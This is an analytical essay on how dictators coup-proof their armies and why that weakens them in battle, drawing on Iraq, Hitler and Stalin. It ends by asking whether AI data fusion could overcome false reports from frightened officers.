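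The improvement didn't last, and Talmadge attributes Iraq's poor performance in 1991 and 2003 partly to another change in what Saddam feared. In the 1991 Gulf War, Guard units suffered heavy losses and achieved little against the American-led coalition. But the Guard also proved its value to the regime. Defeated regular troops rose against Saddam near Basra in the south, and the revolt spread up the main roads at just over 100 kilometres a day, reaching Karbala, south of Baghdad, in six days. At least two Guard brigades had been in Baghdad that January, and the city stayed quiet while Guard forces crushed the rebellion elsewhere.

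### The controls of 2003

By 2003 Saddam again saw a coup as the greatest danger. Several plots had failed during the 1990s, at least one of them involving members of the Republican Guard. The regime responded by creating the Fedayeen Saddam militia, the Al-Quds force and the Special Republican Guard, which protected Saddam from threats including the ordinary Guard. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, the aim was to leave the military too splintered to organize a coup.

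Saddam's controls now covered nearly every step a plotter would have to take. The competing forces had separate chains of command. No regular army or Republican Guard unit could deploy inside Baghdad. Relatives and members of Saddam's clan held the main defence posts and field commands, and they often had little military ability. Saddam also feared that an exercise might turn into a coup, so he forbade rigorous training and severely restricted unit movements.

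Saddam's security precautions made central command even harder to exercise. He moved often between safe houses, refused to use the telephone and told very few people where he was, so officers had difficulty reaching him for permission. Better communications could speed up such a system only if the ruler was willing to use them, and a ruler who worries about assassins may prefer to stay off the network. Saddam also received poor information, because senior officers routinely misled him about the state of their forces.

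American troops captured Baghdad in less than three weeks. RAND attributes the weak resistance to four groups of causes: Saddam's misjudgements and preoccupation with internal threats, poor strategy and equipment, low morale, and the superior firepower of the American forces. Any one of them might have compromised the defence. Saddam had expected at most a limited attack, and thought that if the Americans invaded, Iraqi resistance would force them to negotiate. An army free of his controls would probably still have lost, although it might have made the invasion slower and harder. The war against Iran is better evidence of the harm the controls did, because Iraq's performance changed while its opponent stayed the same.

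### Measuring the cost in battle

Statistical studies cover many more wars than Talmadge's cases, though in less detail. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, combine data on battlefield outcomes with data on coup-proofing. They argue that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate different units. They find that the more a country coup-proofs relative to its opponent, the worse it fights.

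This comparison helps explain the stalemate between Iran and Iraq, whose governments had both crippled their armies. It also means that a ruler with weakened neighbours can safely impose tighter control than one who faces a well-run army. If AI reduced the drawbacks of central command for every government at once, a ruler might gain little advantage in war by adopting AI but could lose a good deal by not adopting it.

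Battlefield outcomes are hard to measure. Talmadge points out that low casualties can reflect great skill, as with the Americans in 1991, or a rapid collapse, as with the South Koreans in 1950. A ruler who knows that coup-proofing has weakened the army may also avoid fighting, so the wars that do happen may leave out some of the weakest armies. And the rulers who coup-proof most may command divided armies that would fight badly even without coup-proofing.

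A national average can also hide large differences within a country. Troops generally do worse the farther they fight from the capital, and *Capital gains* (2026) argues that the size of this effect depends on how heavily the ruler counterbalances.

### Measuring the protection against coups

In return, the ruler is supposed to be safer. Researchers have mostly tested this through counterbalancing, because separate forces are easier to count across countries than rules about who may move a battalion. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power. Researchers can't tell from such studies whether the extra forces kept those rulers in office, because the studies leave out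 rulers who did the same and fell.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with separate armed forces. To find out why, she studied 16 attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. She found more support for the idea that some soldiers have a reason to resist than for the idea that separate forces make it hard for plotters to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may expect a new government to disband their unit, so they fight for the old one. This evidence suggests that having an armed force that would lose its position in a coup protects a ruler more than keeping officers from talking to one another.

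Guards can also protect the ruler more directly. Matthews collected data on what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Attempts were significantly more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader. Plotters were much less likely to capture the leader when an independent presidential guard was stationed nearby.

However, counterbalancing does not seem to deter coup attempts. De Bruin finds no association between counterbalancing and fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches, suggests in its summary of the 2018 article that such drawbacks explain why counterbalancing is not more widespread.

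The two effects can cancel out, as in this hypothetical example. If a ruler faces a 6 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, the yearly risk of losing power to a coup is 3 percent. A new guard that cuts the success rate to one third lowers this risk to 2 percent. But if resentment of the guard raises the yearly chance of an attempt to 9 percent, the risk returns to 3 percent until the army gets used to the new force.

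The type of force may matter too. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, new popular militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police have no statistically significant effect. The book's case studies differ slightly from this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and survived, but Modibo Keita was overthrown in Mali despite his militia, and Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana despite his presidential guard. So even if guards don't provoke more coup attempts on average, a ruler can't rely on one for protection.

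### Rulers in danger coup-proof the most

The rise in attempts after a ruler creates a new force has two possible explanations. The force may anger the army, or the ruler may have created it because a coup was already likely. De Bruin favours the first but acknowledges that her data can't rule out the second. Another invented example shows how misleading the figures can be. Suppose counterbalancing reduces every ruler's risk of a coup attempt by a quarter, from 20 to 15 percent a year for rulers in danger and from 2 to 1.5 percent for secure ones. Suppose also that 80 of 100 endangered rulers counterbalance, but only 20 of 100 secure rulers do:

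| | With counterbalancing | Without counterbalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers in danger | 80 rulers, 12 attempts | 20 rulers, 4 attempts |
| Secure rulers | 20 rulers, 0.3 attempts | 80 rulers, 1.6 attempts |
| All rulers | 100 rulers, 12.3 attempts | 100 rulers, 5.6 attempts |

Rulers who counterbalance face more than twice as many coup attempts as rulers who do not, even though counterbalancing helps all of them. A researcher who could not tell which rulers were in danger would conclude that counterbalancing causes coups.

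There is good evidence that rulers respond to danger in this way. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*), Kyzym (2025) argues that timing helps explain how dictators manage to counterbalance the army by dividing their forces, even though it might retaliate. They are more likely to do this after a failed coup. Kyzym tests this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in counterbalancing in countries that had a failed coup with changes over the same period in countries that did not. This removes fixed differences between countries, such as a long history of military rule, but works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The effect of a failed coup is statistically significant but moderate, and Kyzym illustrates it with Sierra Leone and Turkey. The study explains when rulers counterbalance,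 but not whether the new forces then prevent the next coup.

Other researchers disagree about the benefit. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), which covers the world from 1961 to 2000, links larger paramilitary forces to fewer coup attempts. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) cite a study that found no evidence that splitting the military into rival organizations reduces coup attempts or their success. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count the forces. A reviewer for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, whose own earlier research gave little sign that counterbalancing prevents coups, asked whether De Bruin's finding on coup success would hold with other measures. For now, the evidence that separate forces help defeat a coup is stronger than the evidence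 that they deter one.

A failed coup can still do great damage. De Bruin finds that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. In the Dominican Republic, the 1963 coup was bloodless, but a 1965 attempt led to civil war.

Coup-proofing can also encourage rebels who are not involved in any coup. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011 and found that heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, and with no change when it was low. Coup-proofed states often have well-armed, well-trained guard units that could fight an insurgency, but Powell explains the finding by arguing that a ruler who expects a coup hesitates to send them away from the capital.

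## Hitler and Stalin as direct commanders

Adolf Hitler and Joseph Stalin both personally directed military operations during the Second World War, and both lost whole armies by refusing to let them retreat. This kind of micromanagement has three common explanations. A ruler who fears disloyalty takes decisions away from officers because they might use their freedom against the regime. A ruler who believes in his own genius overrules even loyal officers because he expects to make better decisions. The third explanation, a shortage of time and information, mainly accounts for why central decisions go wrong. Reports arrive late, nobody can study them all, and the ruler imposes one rule on every unit.

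These explanations can be tested against what the two men did. If a ruler persists after accurate reports reach him, ignorance can't be the reason. If he leaves the troops best placed for a coup under a single general, fear of a coup probably isn't the reason.

### The halt order before Moscow

In early December 1941 a Soviet counteroffensive hit Army Group Centre, the German force that had been trying to take Moscow. On 18 December the army group received an order from Hitler forbidding larger withdrawals. Officers were to compel their troops to "fanatical resistance", even where the enemy had broken through beside or behind them. The next day Hitler took direct command of the army.

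Hitler knew how bad the situation was. According to *The Counteroffensive*, part of the US Army's history of the campaign, the army group's commander, Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, warned him by telephone on the night of 16 December that the front might rip open at any hour. Hitler replied that he would have to take that chance.

He had taken some time to reach this position. On 14 December he refused a general withdrawal, on the 15th his headquarters announced that several armies could go back 30 to 40 miles, and on the 16th he told Bock not to retreat a step. After the order, Bock's successor, Günther von Kluge, repeatedly asked for exceptions. At 11:30 p.m. on New Year's Eve, Kluge telephoned to request freedom of action, and Hitler called back an hour later to refuse, according to the second part of *The Counteroffensive*. Communications were quick, but changing Hitler's mind could take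 days or weeks. He agreed to a gradual withdrawal to a shorter line only on 15 January 1942, according to Global Village Space's *The Red Army's Winter Counterattack 80 Years Ago*.

By then the army group had suffered badly. On 28 December one division reported that an infantry regiment was down to 200 men, with its machine-gun crews dead beside their frozen weapons. But retreating also caused heavy losses. One armoured group had lost 289 tanks by the time it stopped at a river, because crews had to destroy or abandon vehicles that could not move through the snow. Hitler gave the loss of heavy weapons as his main reason for standing still.

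Some of Hitler's officers later agreed with him. Günther Blumentritt, chief of staff of one of the armies involved, wrote after the war that the order to hold was "undoubtedly correct" and had prevented a catastrophe. His judgment deserves some weight because German generals usually had more to gain by blaming Hitler. The commanders were also unsure at the time. Bock admitted that he couldn't tell whether holding or retreating was more dangerous, and Kluge proposed a retreat without knowing which line he wanted to reach. General Georg-Hans Reinhardt opposed withdrawing because his equipment was frozen in and his troops would have had to leave with only their rifles.

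Stahel (2024), in *Hitler's 'Halt Order'*, argues that the army group survived because officers did not apply the order rigidly. Some sectors were quiet while others were close to collapse, so a single rule made no sense. Kluge told General Heinz Guderian that troops need not hold ground if they would be wiped out. The German army had long taught officers to use their initiative within a general plan, and many still did. Stahel draws on letters and diaries from December 1941, which are harder to dismiss than memoirs written after defeat. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the order may have discouraged a rout while officers who applied it flexibly reduced the losses it caused.

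Hitler's arguments suggest that he trusted his own judgement more than his generals'. He told Kluge that in the First World War he had seen troops hold their positions through ten-day bombardments when only a tenth of them survived. Kluge answered that France had not been so cold and that his men were exhausted. Hitler said that in that case the German army was finished, and hung up. He also overruled his commanders on small matters. In November he had recalled a new artillery shell that could pierce Soviet armour because he feared that the enemy would copy it, and he withheld it despite almost daily requests from the front.

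Fear of disloyalty explains less of Hitler's direct command. He dismissed Guderian for withdrawing without permission in a losing battle, not for plotting against him. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of the German high command describes how Hitler had also weakened the army as an institution by creating a separate armed forces staff, which reduced the Army General Staff's power. But when he took over the army, he left General Friedrich Fromm in command of all army troops inside Germany, which gave Fromm enough power to control the state. A ruler mainly worried about a coup would be unlikely to do that, and the plotters of 20 July 1944 tried to use those troops against Hitler.

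Hitler had time to review only a fraction of the crises along the front, but he caused much of this shortage himself. If he had let each army commander decide on local withdrawals, he would have had far fewer requests to consider.

### The airlift to Stalingrad

Hitler's personal command worked better in preparing for the battle of Stalingrad than in the battle itself. From mid-August 1942 he worried that the Soviets would attack across the River Don, northwest of the city, where Germany's Romanian allies held the line. German army intelligence expected the main blow to fall much farther north, near Moscow. In early November Hitler ordered three divisions from the English Channel to the threatened sector, but they needed at least four weeks to arrive. The Soviets attacked where he had feared on 19 November.

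The next day Hitler asked Hans Jeschonnek, the air force's chief of staff, whether aircraft could supply the Sixth Army if it was cut off in Stalingrad. Jeschonnek said they could if bombers joined the transport planes and the airfields stayed open. Both men thought a relief force would soon break through. Hitler made his decision in about two days, and on 21 November he ordered the army to stand firm.

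Jeschonnek based his answer on an earlier airlift to 100,000 troops at Demyansk. It had delivered 300 tons a day, and the air force had needed almost 500 aircraft to keep about 150 flying because so many were out of service in winter. At Stalingrad about 250,000 men were trapped. Supplying them at the same rate would have taken 750 tons a day and some 1,250 aircraft, and the Soviet air force was much stronger than it had been at Demyansk. The Sixth Army soon lowered its request to 500 tons a day, but the airlift averaged little more than 100.

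Hayward's *Stalingrad* (1997) shows that the local air commanders knew this from the start. Wolfram von Richthofen, the region's air fleet commander, spent 21 November telephoning senior officers to tell them that the airlift was impossible. Hitler liked and respected Richthofen, but nobody would put his call through, and Hitler learned of his opposition only much later. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, did reach Hitler. HistoryNet quotes Göring as later recalling that Hitler told him the Sixth Army was lost if the air force couldn't supply it. Göring felt that he had to agree, or he and the air force would take the blame.

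Of Hitler's decisions on the eastern front described here, the order to hold Stalingrad best supports the idea that he lacked information. He had to decide quickly, and the officer with him gave him a poor estimate. But better information arrived soon afterwards. On 22 November Maximilian von Weichs, who commanded the army group, warned the high command that the available aircraft could carry only a tenth of what the army needed. A few days later, calculations at Hitler's own headquarters confirmed that the tonnage was almost impossible to deliver, but Hitler did not withdraw the order.

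Hitler had promised the German public in September that nobody would drive his troops out of Stalingrad. He had staked his reputation for genius on the city, so admitting that the position was hopeless meant admitting he had been wrong. In December Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, who was leading the relief attempt, saw a breakout as the only solution if supply by air could not be guaranteed, but Hitler still put off a decision.

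A breakout in November might have failed as well. The Sixth Army was short of fuel and would have had to leave behind its heavy weapons and about 15,000 sick and wounded. Friedrich Paulus, its commander, thought a breakout would probably end in disaster. But the army stayed and was almost completely lost. Hayward counts more than 150,000 German and allied soldiers killed or wounded in and around the city and 108,000 captured, of whom 6,000 returned to Germany. Akins, in *The Ghosts of Stalingrad*, puts the number who survived captivity at about 5,000.

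### Armour in Normandy and the generals' version

Before the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, Hitler's field commanders disagreed over whether to keep tanks close to the beaches or hold them inland for a large counterattack. Hitler divided the tanks among these commanders and kept several divisions in a reserve that could move only with his approval. Before dawn on 6 June, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, asked for two of those reserve divisions. Hitler was asleep, and his staff would not release them without him. Permission came roughly ten hours later. By then, the morning cloud that might have hidden the columns from Allied aircraft had cleared.

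Lack of time and information explains much of this delay. Hitler's staff did not know whether Normandy was the main landing or a diversion, and many German generals expected the main attack near Calais. But Hitler had made himself the only person who could release the tanks, so they had to wait whenever he was unavailable. There is little sign that he held them back because he feared what their commanders might do with them.

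It is hard to say how much the ten-hour delay weakened the German defence. The Allies put about 156,000 troops ashore that day, and German armour moving towards the coast would have faced air attacks and naval guns even if it had started earlier. Local control did not guarantee speed either, since the 21st Panzer Division was already near Caen and did not belong to Hitler's reserve, yet it attacked towards the sea only in the late afternoon.

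The generals who survived the war had a motive to blame Hitler alone for ruining their plans. HistoryNet describes their memoirs as self-serving and points to feuds, poor intelligence and confused strategy throughout the high command. Megargee's *Inside Hitler's High Command* (2000) similarly concludes, according to a review, that Hitler's senior advisers were as short-sighted about strategy as he was. One example of an unreliable memoir is Guderian's, which says he visited the front on 22 December 1941 to explain Hitler's orders. This does not fit what he was telling the army group at the time.

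Hitler was sometimes right to overrule his commanders. In August 1941 they wanted to keep driving towards Moscow, and they lobbied him individually and in groups, according to Chrisman, writing for the Warfare History Network. Hitler instead sent their armoured forces in different directions, and one turned south and helped to trap the Soviet armies at Kiev. The diversion produced one of the largest victories of the war, though historians still argue over whether it cost Germany its chance to take Moscow.

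### Stalin's purge and the defence of Kiev

Stalin's fear of his officers is much easier to document. In June 1937 a secret court sentenced Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders to death for an alleged anti-Soviet conspiracy, and the regime executed them that night. Soviet authorities later cleared them. The purge of 1937 and 1938 killed three of the army's five marshals and dismissed roughly 34,000 officers, about a third of whom had returned by 1940. A further purge between October 1940 and February 1942 hit the air force especially hard.

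The purge explains only part of the army's weakness in 1941. The army had more than tripled in size since 1937 and would have been short of experienced officers anyway. The purge also taught surviving officers that a decision Stalin disliked could be fatal. Kirill Anderson, interviewed in *Stalin and his generals*, says that the regime executed many generals in 1941 for abandoning positions or towns to the Germans.

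In the summer of 1941, soon after the German invasion, Stalin took formal control of operations by re-establishing the Stavka, the supreme headquarters, and making himself Supreme Commander (History Review, 2008). He also brought back a system of shared command he had dropped in 1940, in which a unit's commander needed the agreement of a political commissar.

Stalin had ample warning at Kiev. In late July General Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the General Staff, advised him to give up the city and soon lost that post. On 11 September Marshal Semyon Budyonny, who commanded the whole southwestern sector, asked to withdraw before the Germans closed their ring. Stalin refused and replaced him with Marshal Semyon Timoshenko. The ring had closed by 16 September, when Timoshenko gave oral permission to retreat. Mikhail Kirponos, the general in charge at Kiev, would not act without confirmation from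 Moscow, which arrived late on 17 September, more than six days after Budyonny's request.

The Germans claimed 665,000 prisoners, and Kirponos died trying to escape. Stalin's refusal looks like misplaced confidence, since his commanders had warned him and he believed a counterattack could stop the German armour. Fear of disloyalty also affected the outcome. Because of the earlier terror, Kirponos had good reason to think he might be executed for retreating on a spoken order, and this added at least a day to the delay after his direct superior had decided to withdraw.

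### Kharkov, May 1942

The defeat at Kharkov eight months later fits the usual picture of a meddling dictator less well. After the successful defence of Moscow, Stalin wanted to keep attacking. *Prelude to Fall Blau* describes him as hubristic and says his horrified headquarters staff could only go along with him. But the plan for Kharkov came from Timoshenko's command, which first proposed a much larger offensive and asked for 34 more rifle divisions. The chief of the General Staff persuaded Stalin to reduce the plan, and Stalin provided 10 divisions. His staff also pointed out the danger of attacking out of a bulge in the front that the Germans could cut off, but Timoshenko convinced him that the operation would succeed.

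The attack began on 12 May and made good progress, but on the 17th German forces struck the southern side of the bulge. *Active Defense, South*, another part of the US Army's history, compares the conflicting accounts of what happened next. Aleksandr Vasilevsky, the acting chief of the General Staff, proposed halting the offensive. Stalin consulted Timoshenko, who said that he could continue and still stop the Germans. Nikita Khrushchev, the senior political officer at Timoshenko's headquarters, later claimed that he had appealed to Stalin on the 18th and been refused. Zhukov denied that any such warning came from the front. Timoshenko did not order the attack to stop until the evening of 19 May, more than two days after the Germans struck.

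The Germans counted 240,000 prisoners, more than 1,200 tanks and 2,600 guns. Soviet politics shaped the later argument over who was responsible. Official histories left the battle out while Stalin lived, Khrushchev then used it to attack Stalin's reputation, and Khrushchev's critics later used it against him. In most accounts, though, Stalin received conflicting advice and sided with the commander closest to the fighting. Overconfidence at both levels explains the decision better than fear of disloyalty does. Poor information also contributed, although the General Staff had identified the danger in time. Leaving the decision to Timoshenko would probably have led to the same defeat.

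On the German side, central control helped. Bock, who had returned to command in the south, preferred the ambitious attack to cut off the bulge but recommended a smaller counterattack because it seemed safer. Hitler ordered the ambitious attack and sent every aircraft that could be spared from the Crimea to support it.

### Stalin shares command

During the battle at Kharkov, the Soviets also lost about 176,000 troops on the Kerch Peninsula in the Crimea. Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief political commissar, was there as the Stavka's representative alongside the local commander, Dmitry Kozlov. In this case Moscow gave a sensible order on 10 May to withdraw to a stronger line, but according to Vasilevsky the two men's headquarters delayed the withdrawal for 48 hours. Stalin demoted both men.

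Over the following months Stalin changed how he commanded. Vasilevsky became chief of the General Staff in June and Zhukov became deputy supreme commander in August. *The Change Of Seasons* reports that Stalin had often made strategic decisions in effect alone, consulting whichever members of his headquarters he chose. He now consulted Vasilevsky and Zhukov regularly. In September he sent them to take charge at Stalingrad, and all three men signed the plan for the counteroffensive there.

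Stalin also began to demand initiative from officers he had taught to be afraid. General Konstantin Rokossovsky remembered hearing him question a front commander he had just dismissed. The commander complained that a representative from Moscow had interfered with his orders, but said he hadn't dared to report it. Stalin told him he had been punished because he had a telephone and had failed to use it.

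On 9 October 1942 a decree ended the commissars' share in command. It acknowledged that the system had begun in mistrust of officers, but said the war had produced commanders who would stay loyal "to the death". Commanders could now decide military matters without a commissar's veto, but Stalin could still watch them through their political deputies, who had a separate channel for reporting on them. The number of Communist Party members on military duty had also grown from 654,000 to 1.9 million in two years.

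Stalin's fear of disloyalty explains the original arrangement well, and its decline helps explain the change. Officers had kept fighting through more than a year of disasters, which gave him better evidence of their loyalty than any trial could. He also badly needed competent commanders, much as Saddam Hussein did when he loosened his controls in 1987. Stalin seems to have lost some confidence in his own judgement too, after the offensives he had pressed for that winter and spring had disappointing results.

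Soviet command remained highly centralized, and the Soviet Union won the war. The Stavka kept large reserves under its own control, so it could gather about a million troops and 60 percent of the tanks at the front for the Stalingrad counteroffensive. Zhukov and Vasilevsky represented it in the field and coordinated groups of armies that no local commander could have directed. The Soviet victories show that a central headquarters can work well when it moves reserves between fronts and listens to professional advice. They don't prove that the Soviet command arrangements were better, because the Soviet Union also built about 24,400 tanks in 1942 against Germany's 6,000.

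### What better information could have changed

AI that combined battlefield reports and tested plans would have been most useful where the ruler lacked facts or time. It could have shown Hitler within minutes whether an airlift could supply the army at Stalingrad, so that he did not have to rely on an air force chief who wanted to please him. It might also have helped his staff recognize that Normandy was the main landing, although someone would still have had to wake him or take the authority to act without him.

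Better information from AI would have helped much less before Moscow or at Kiev, where the ruler had heard the essential facts and rejected the advice that followed from them. A leader who trusts his own genius can dismiss a computer's recommendation as easily as a field marshal's. A clearer picture of the enemy also would not have reassured Stalin about the officers he purged in 1937, because he doubted their loyalty.

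Better information could make a stubborn ruler more dangerous to his own army. In December 1941 Kluge learned how far Guderian had retreated only when he read the day's reports late at night. Live tracking of every unit would have shown Hitler such withdrawals as they began. If Stahel is right, the army group survived partly because its officers could withdraw without Hitler's permission.

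## What the ruler cannot find out

In December 1941 Bock and Kluge could telephone Hitler and tell him that the front was close to breaking. Officers who expect prison or execution for bad news are more likely to keep it to themselves. The dictator's information problem is that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn from what they say. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, points out that dictators can command worship but can't tell whether it is genuine. The Roman emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing, and when Greek cities that held musical contests sent him every available prize, he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music.

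Wintrobe concluded that power makes dictators less secure, because it hides discontent from them. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, add that repression also makes discontent easier to crush. In their model, people always appear to support a popular ruler. They also appear to support an unpopular one with a probability *q*, which rises with repression. If the ruler starts with a chance *p* of being popular, the chance after a show of public support is:

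*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*]

Suppose the ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular (*p*). Under mild repression, where a crowd has a 25 percent chance of cheering an unpopular ruler (*q*), cheers raise the chance that he is popular to 73 percent. Under harsh repression, where *q* is 90 percent, they raise it to only 43 percent. The ruler can then call out the security forces, which is a waste if the cheers are sincere, or take the risk that they aren't. A very repressive ruler has forces ready and can use them with little extra effort, so he calls them out whatever the crowd does. A moderately repressive ruler may take the risk and lose power. Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's Communist leader, expected support when he addressed a crowd in Bucharest in late 1989. The crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

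The model is about popular opposition, but a ruler who can't tell which officers are loyal faces a similar choice and may restrict them all, as Saddam Hussein did. Such restrictions can protect a ruler who knows very little about his officers, but in a war he also has to know what his army can do.

### From the lieutenant to the leader's map

Suppose a lieutenant commands four tanks, two of which won't start because the army has no spare parts. His superiors may blame him anyway, so he reports three tanks ready and one under repair. The captain knows that a neighbouring company has claimed full strength, so he rounds up his own figures to match. The colonel summarizes the companies' reports as "battalion ready". The division commander repeats this to the defence ministry, where a staff officer marks a full-strength battalion on the map. Nobody in the chain has told a very large lie, but the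 leader then orders the battalion to hold a road that only a full-strength battalion could hold.

Bad news can also get lost on its way to the ruler. If a report passes through six officers and each forwards bad news four times out of five, it reaches the ruler only 26 percent of the time. If each forwards it half the time, the figure is below 2 percent, so a ruler who hears no complaints can infer almost nothing from that.

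Lies are also hard to take back. An officer who wants to correct last month's report has to admit that it was false, and his superior has to admit having passed it on. An inspector from outside the unit could expose them both, but he may also fear the leader's reaction.

### False reports in Iraq

After the American invasion of 2003, Iraqi officers described how subordinates had lied to their superiors. General Ghanem Abdullah Azawi, an engineer in the air defence command, said the country had had practically no air defence since 1991. Whenever anyone asked about the equipment, he and his colleagues said it was very good. Azawi, whom RAND quotes, said each man lied to the next, from the first lieutenant up to Saddam.

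Saddam also ordered his artillery specialists to build a 210-millimetre cannon. They knew their design would never work, but they built a full-scale model and submitted fake performance records. One of them, General Yasin Mohammad Taha Joubouri, recalled that Saddam gave them awards and presents.

False reports like these also wasted money. The Military Industrial Commission, which developed Iraq's weapons, listed more than 170 research projects worth over 320 million dinars in its 2002–2003 report. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, a senior Iraqi official alleged that the commission's leaders promised weapons they knew Iraq couldn't make and faked designs when Saddam asked about progress. A Republican Guard officer complained that the army, meanwhile, could not get simple things.

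Saddam's son Qusay, who supervised the Republican Guard, was afraid of him too. In late 2002 he told his father that Iraq was ten times more powerful than in 1991. Abd-al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry, says he replied at once that it was a hundred times weaker, because the people were not ready to fight. Saddam said nothing and Qusay was angry. The story depends on Huwaysh's word, and he had a reputation to repair, since other officials accused the weapons commission of lying.

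The false reports continued during the invasion. Leaders of the Al-Quds militia in central Iraq assured a military adviser that 30,000 men were ready, but when he inspected the militia he found less than a tenth of them. That same day, the army command announced that Al-Quds fighters elsewhere had driven back an enemy force and destroyed seven vehicles, in a battle that never took place. One Republican Guard division commander admitted that he had continually sent Qusay false news of victories.

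These witnesses came from different services and told similar stories, although many were prisoners, and blaming fear of Saddam helped excuse their conduct. Other evidence also supports their accounts. What Iraq's information minister told foreign journalists sounded absurd abroad, but it closely matched what Baath Party officials were reporting to Baghdad from the battlefield.

Saddam was partly responsible for his own ignorance. He had once visited units and asked pointed questions, but by 2003 he relied on what officers told him.

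### What a data-fusion system takes in

Data fusion can help with this problem if some of its information reaches the leader without passing through frightened officers. Its inputs are of three kinds, and people can falsify all of them:

| Input | Examples | Who can falsify it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Satellite images, drone video, radar | The enemy, or the ruler's own officers | Using decoys, camouflage or jamming; making broken equipment look sound |
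| Automatic equipment data | Engine hours, fuel levels, location signals | Crews, mechanics, database staff, manufacturers | Idling an engine to add hours; moving a tracker to another vehicle; editing records |
| Human reports | Readiness returns, claims of enemy losses, assessments of morale | Anyone between the lieutenant and the palace | Inventing, rounding up, omitting or delaying |

A sensor-fed system relies mainly on the first two kinds of input, which devices record, while a report-fed system relies mainly on what people choose to tell it. A frightened officer will find the sensor-fed system harder to deceive, because faking sensor data usually takes more work than writing a false report.

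Subordinates can still deceive the ruler, as a story about some seventy broken Iraqi military vehicles shows. In late 2000 Saddam told his son Qusay to deal with them, and Qusay paid Republican Guard mechanics to repair them. Qusay's representative then found the vehicles freshly painted and parked in two rows of thirty-five. A satellite photograph would have shown the same thing. But a second inspection required drivers to move the vehicles across the park, and none would start. Qusay had already told Saddam that they worked, so he ordered his staff to keep the result from his father. The full-scale model of the cannon could have fooled a camera in the same way.

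Automatic engine data would probably have exposed the seventy vehicles, since an engine that never runs records no hours. But someone with access to the records can change them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a civilian example from China, where a colour-coded app controlled people's movements during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2022 officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red, falsely marking them as health risks, to stop them travelling to a protest. A mechanic with access to a tank's records could similarly clear a fault warning.

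False reports can also get into a sensor-fed system through its training data. Software that estimates readiness from images or engine data learns from past examples of ready and unready units. If mechanics recorded broken tanks as sound, the software will learn to classify similar tanks as sound, however good its cameras are.

### When the satellite and the report disagree

Suppose the system initially puts the chance that a tank battalion is ready for battle at 50 percent. The battalion's commander then reports that it is ready, but two weeks of satellite images show its tanks standing in rows with no fresh tracks. The system has to weigh the report against the images.

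Suppose that in an honest army, 95 percent of ready battalions report that they are ready, and 10 percent of unready ones do too. A report of readiness then favours readiness by 9.5 to 1. Suppose also that images show the battalion's tanks have not moved for two weeks, which happens in 20 percent of ready battalions and 80 percent of unready ones. The images favour unreadiness by 4 to 1. Together, the report and the images favour readiness by about 2.4 to 1, which makes the chance that the battalion is ready about 70 percent if the odds were even beforehand.

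In a frightened army, 90 percent of unready battalions also claim to be ready. The claim is then almost worthless as evidence, and the chance that a battalion making it is actually ready falls to 21 percent.

The system can reach the second answer only if it knows how often officers lie. It could estimate this by comparing old reports with old inspections. But if the inspectors lied too, reports will look almost always accurate in the records, and the system will settle on 70 percent. An engineer could enter the figure by hand, but would then be telling the ruler in writing that most commanders of unready units lie to him. Those commanders, some of whom might be the ruler's relatives, would object.

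The ruler's own precautions can make the images less useful. Where he restricts exercises, as Saddam did, ready battalions also sit still. If 70 percent of them do so for two weeks at a time, the images hardly distinguish ready units from unready ones:

| Chance that the battalion is ready | Ready units usually train | Ready units usually sit still |
|---|---|---|
| The system assumes honest reports | 70% | 89% |
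| The system allows for frightened officers | 21% | 48% |

With exercises restricted, a system that accounts for possible lying ends up at 48 percent, almost where it started, while one that assumes honesty becomes more confident than before.

A surprise order to drive the tanks ten kilometres would be a much better test. But a ruler who fears a coup worries about this sort of movement, and someone would still have to report the result honestly.

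### Can sensors bypass frightened officers?

The historian Yuval Harari has argued that AI could turn a dictatorship's desire to concentrate all information in one place from a handicap into a "decisive advantage". *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) quotes this argument to attack it. Harari was writing about governments that watch their citizens, but the idea is at least as plausible for a battlefield, where a camera above a road can show the ruler what is there without relying on officers who may want to please him.

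Such cameras could have helped Iraq a great deal in 2003. None of its aircraft flew during the invasion, and its leaders got most of their intelligence from foreign media and the internet, according to RAND. American forces deliberately bypassed several cities on their way north. Local officials reported that these cities were holding out, and the leadership concluded that the advance had stalled. Drone video of the highways could have corrected this mistake within hours, if the drones had survived American air attacks.

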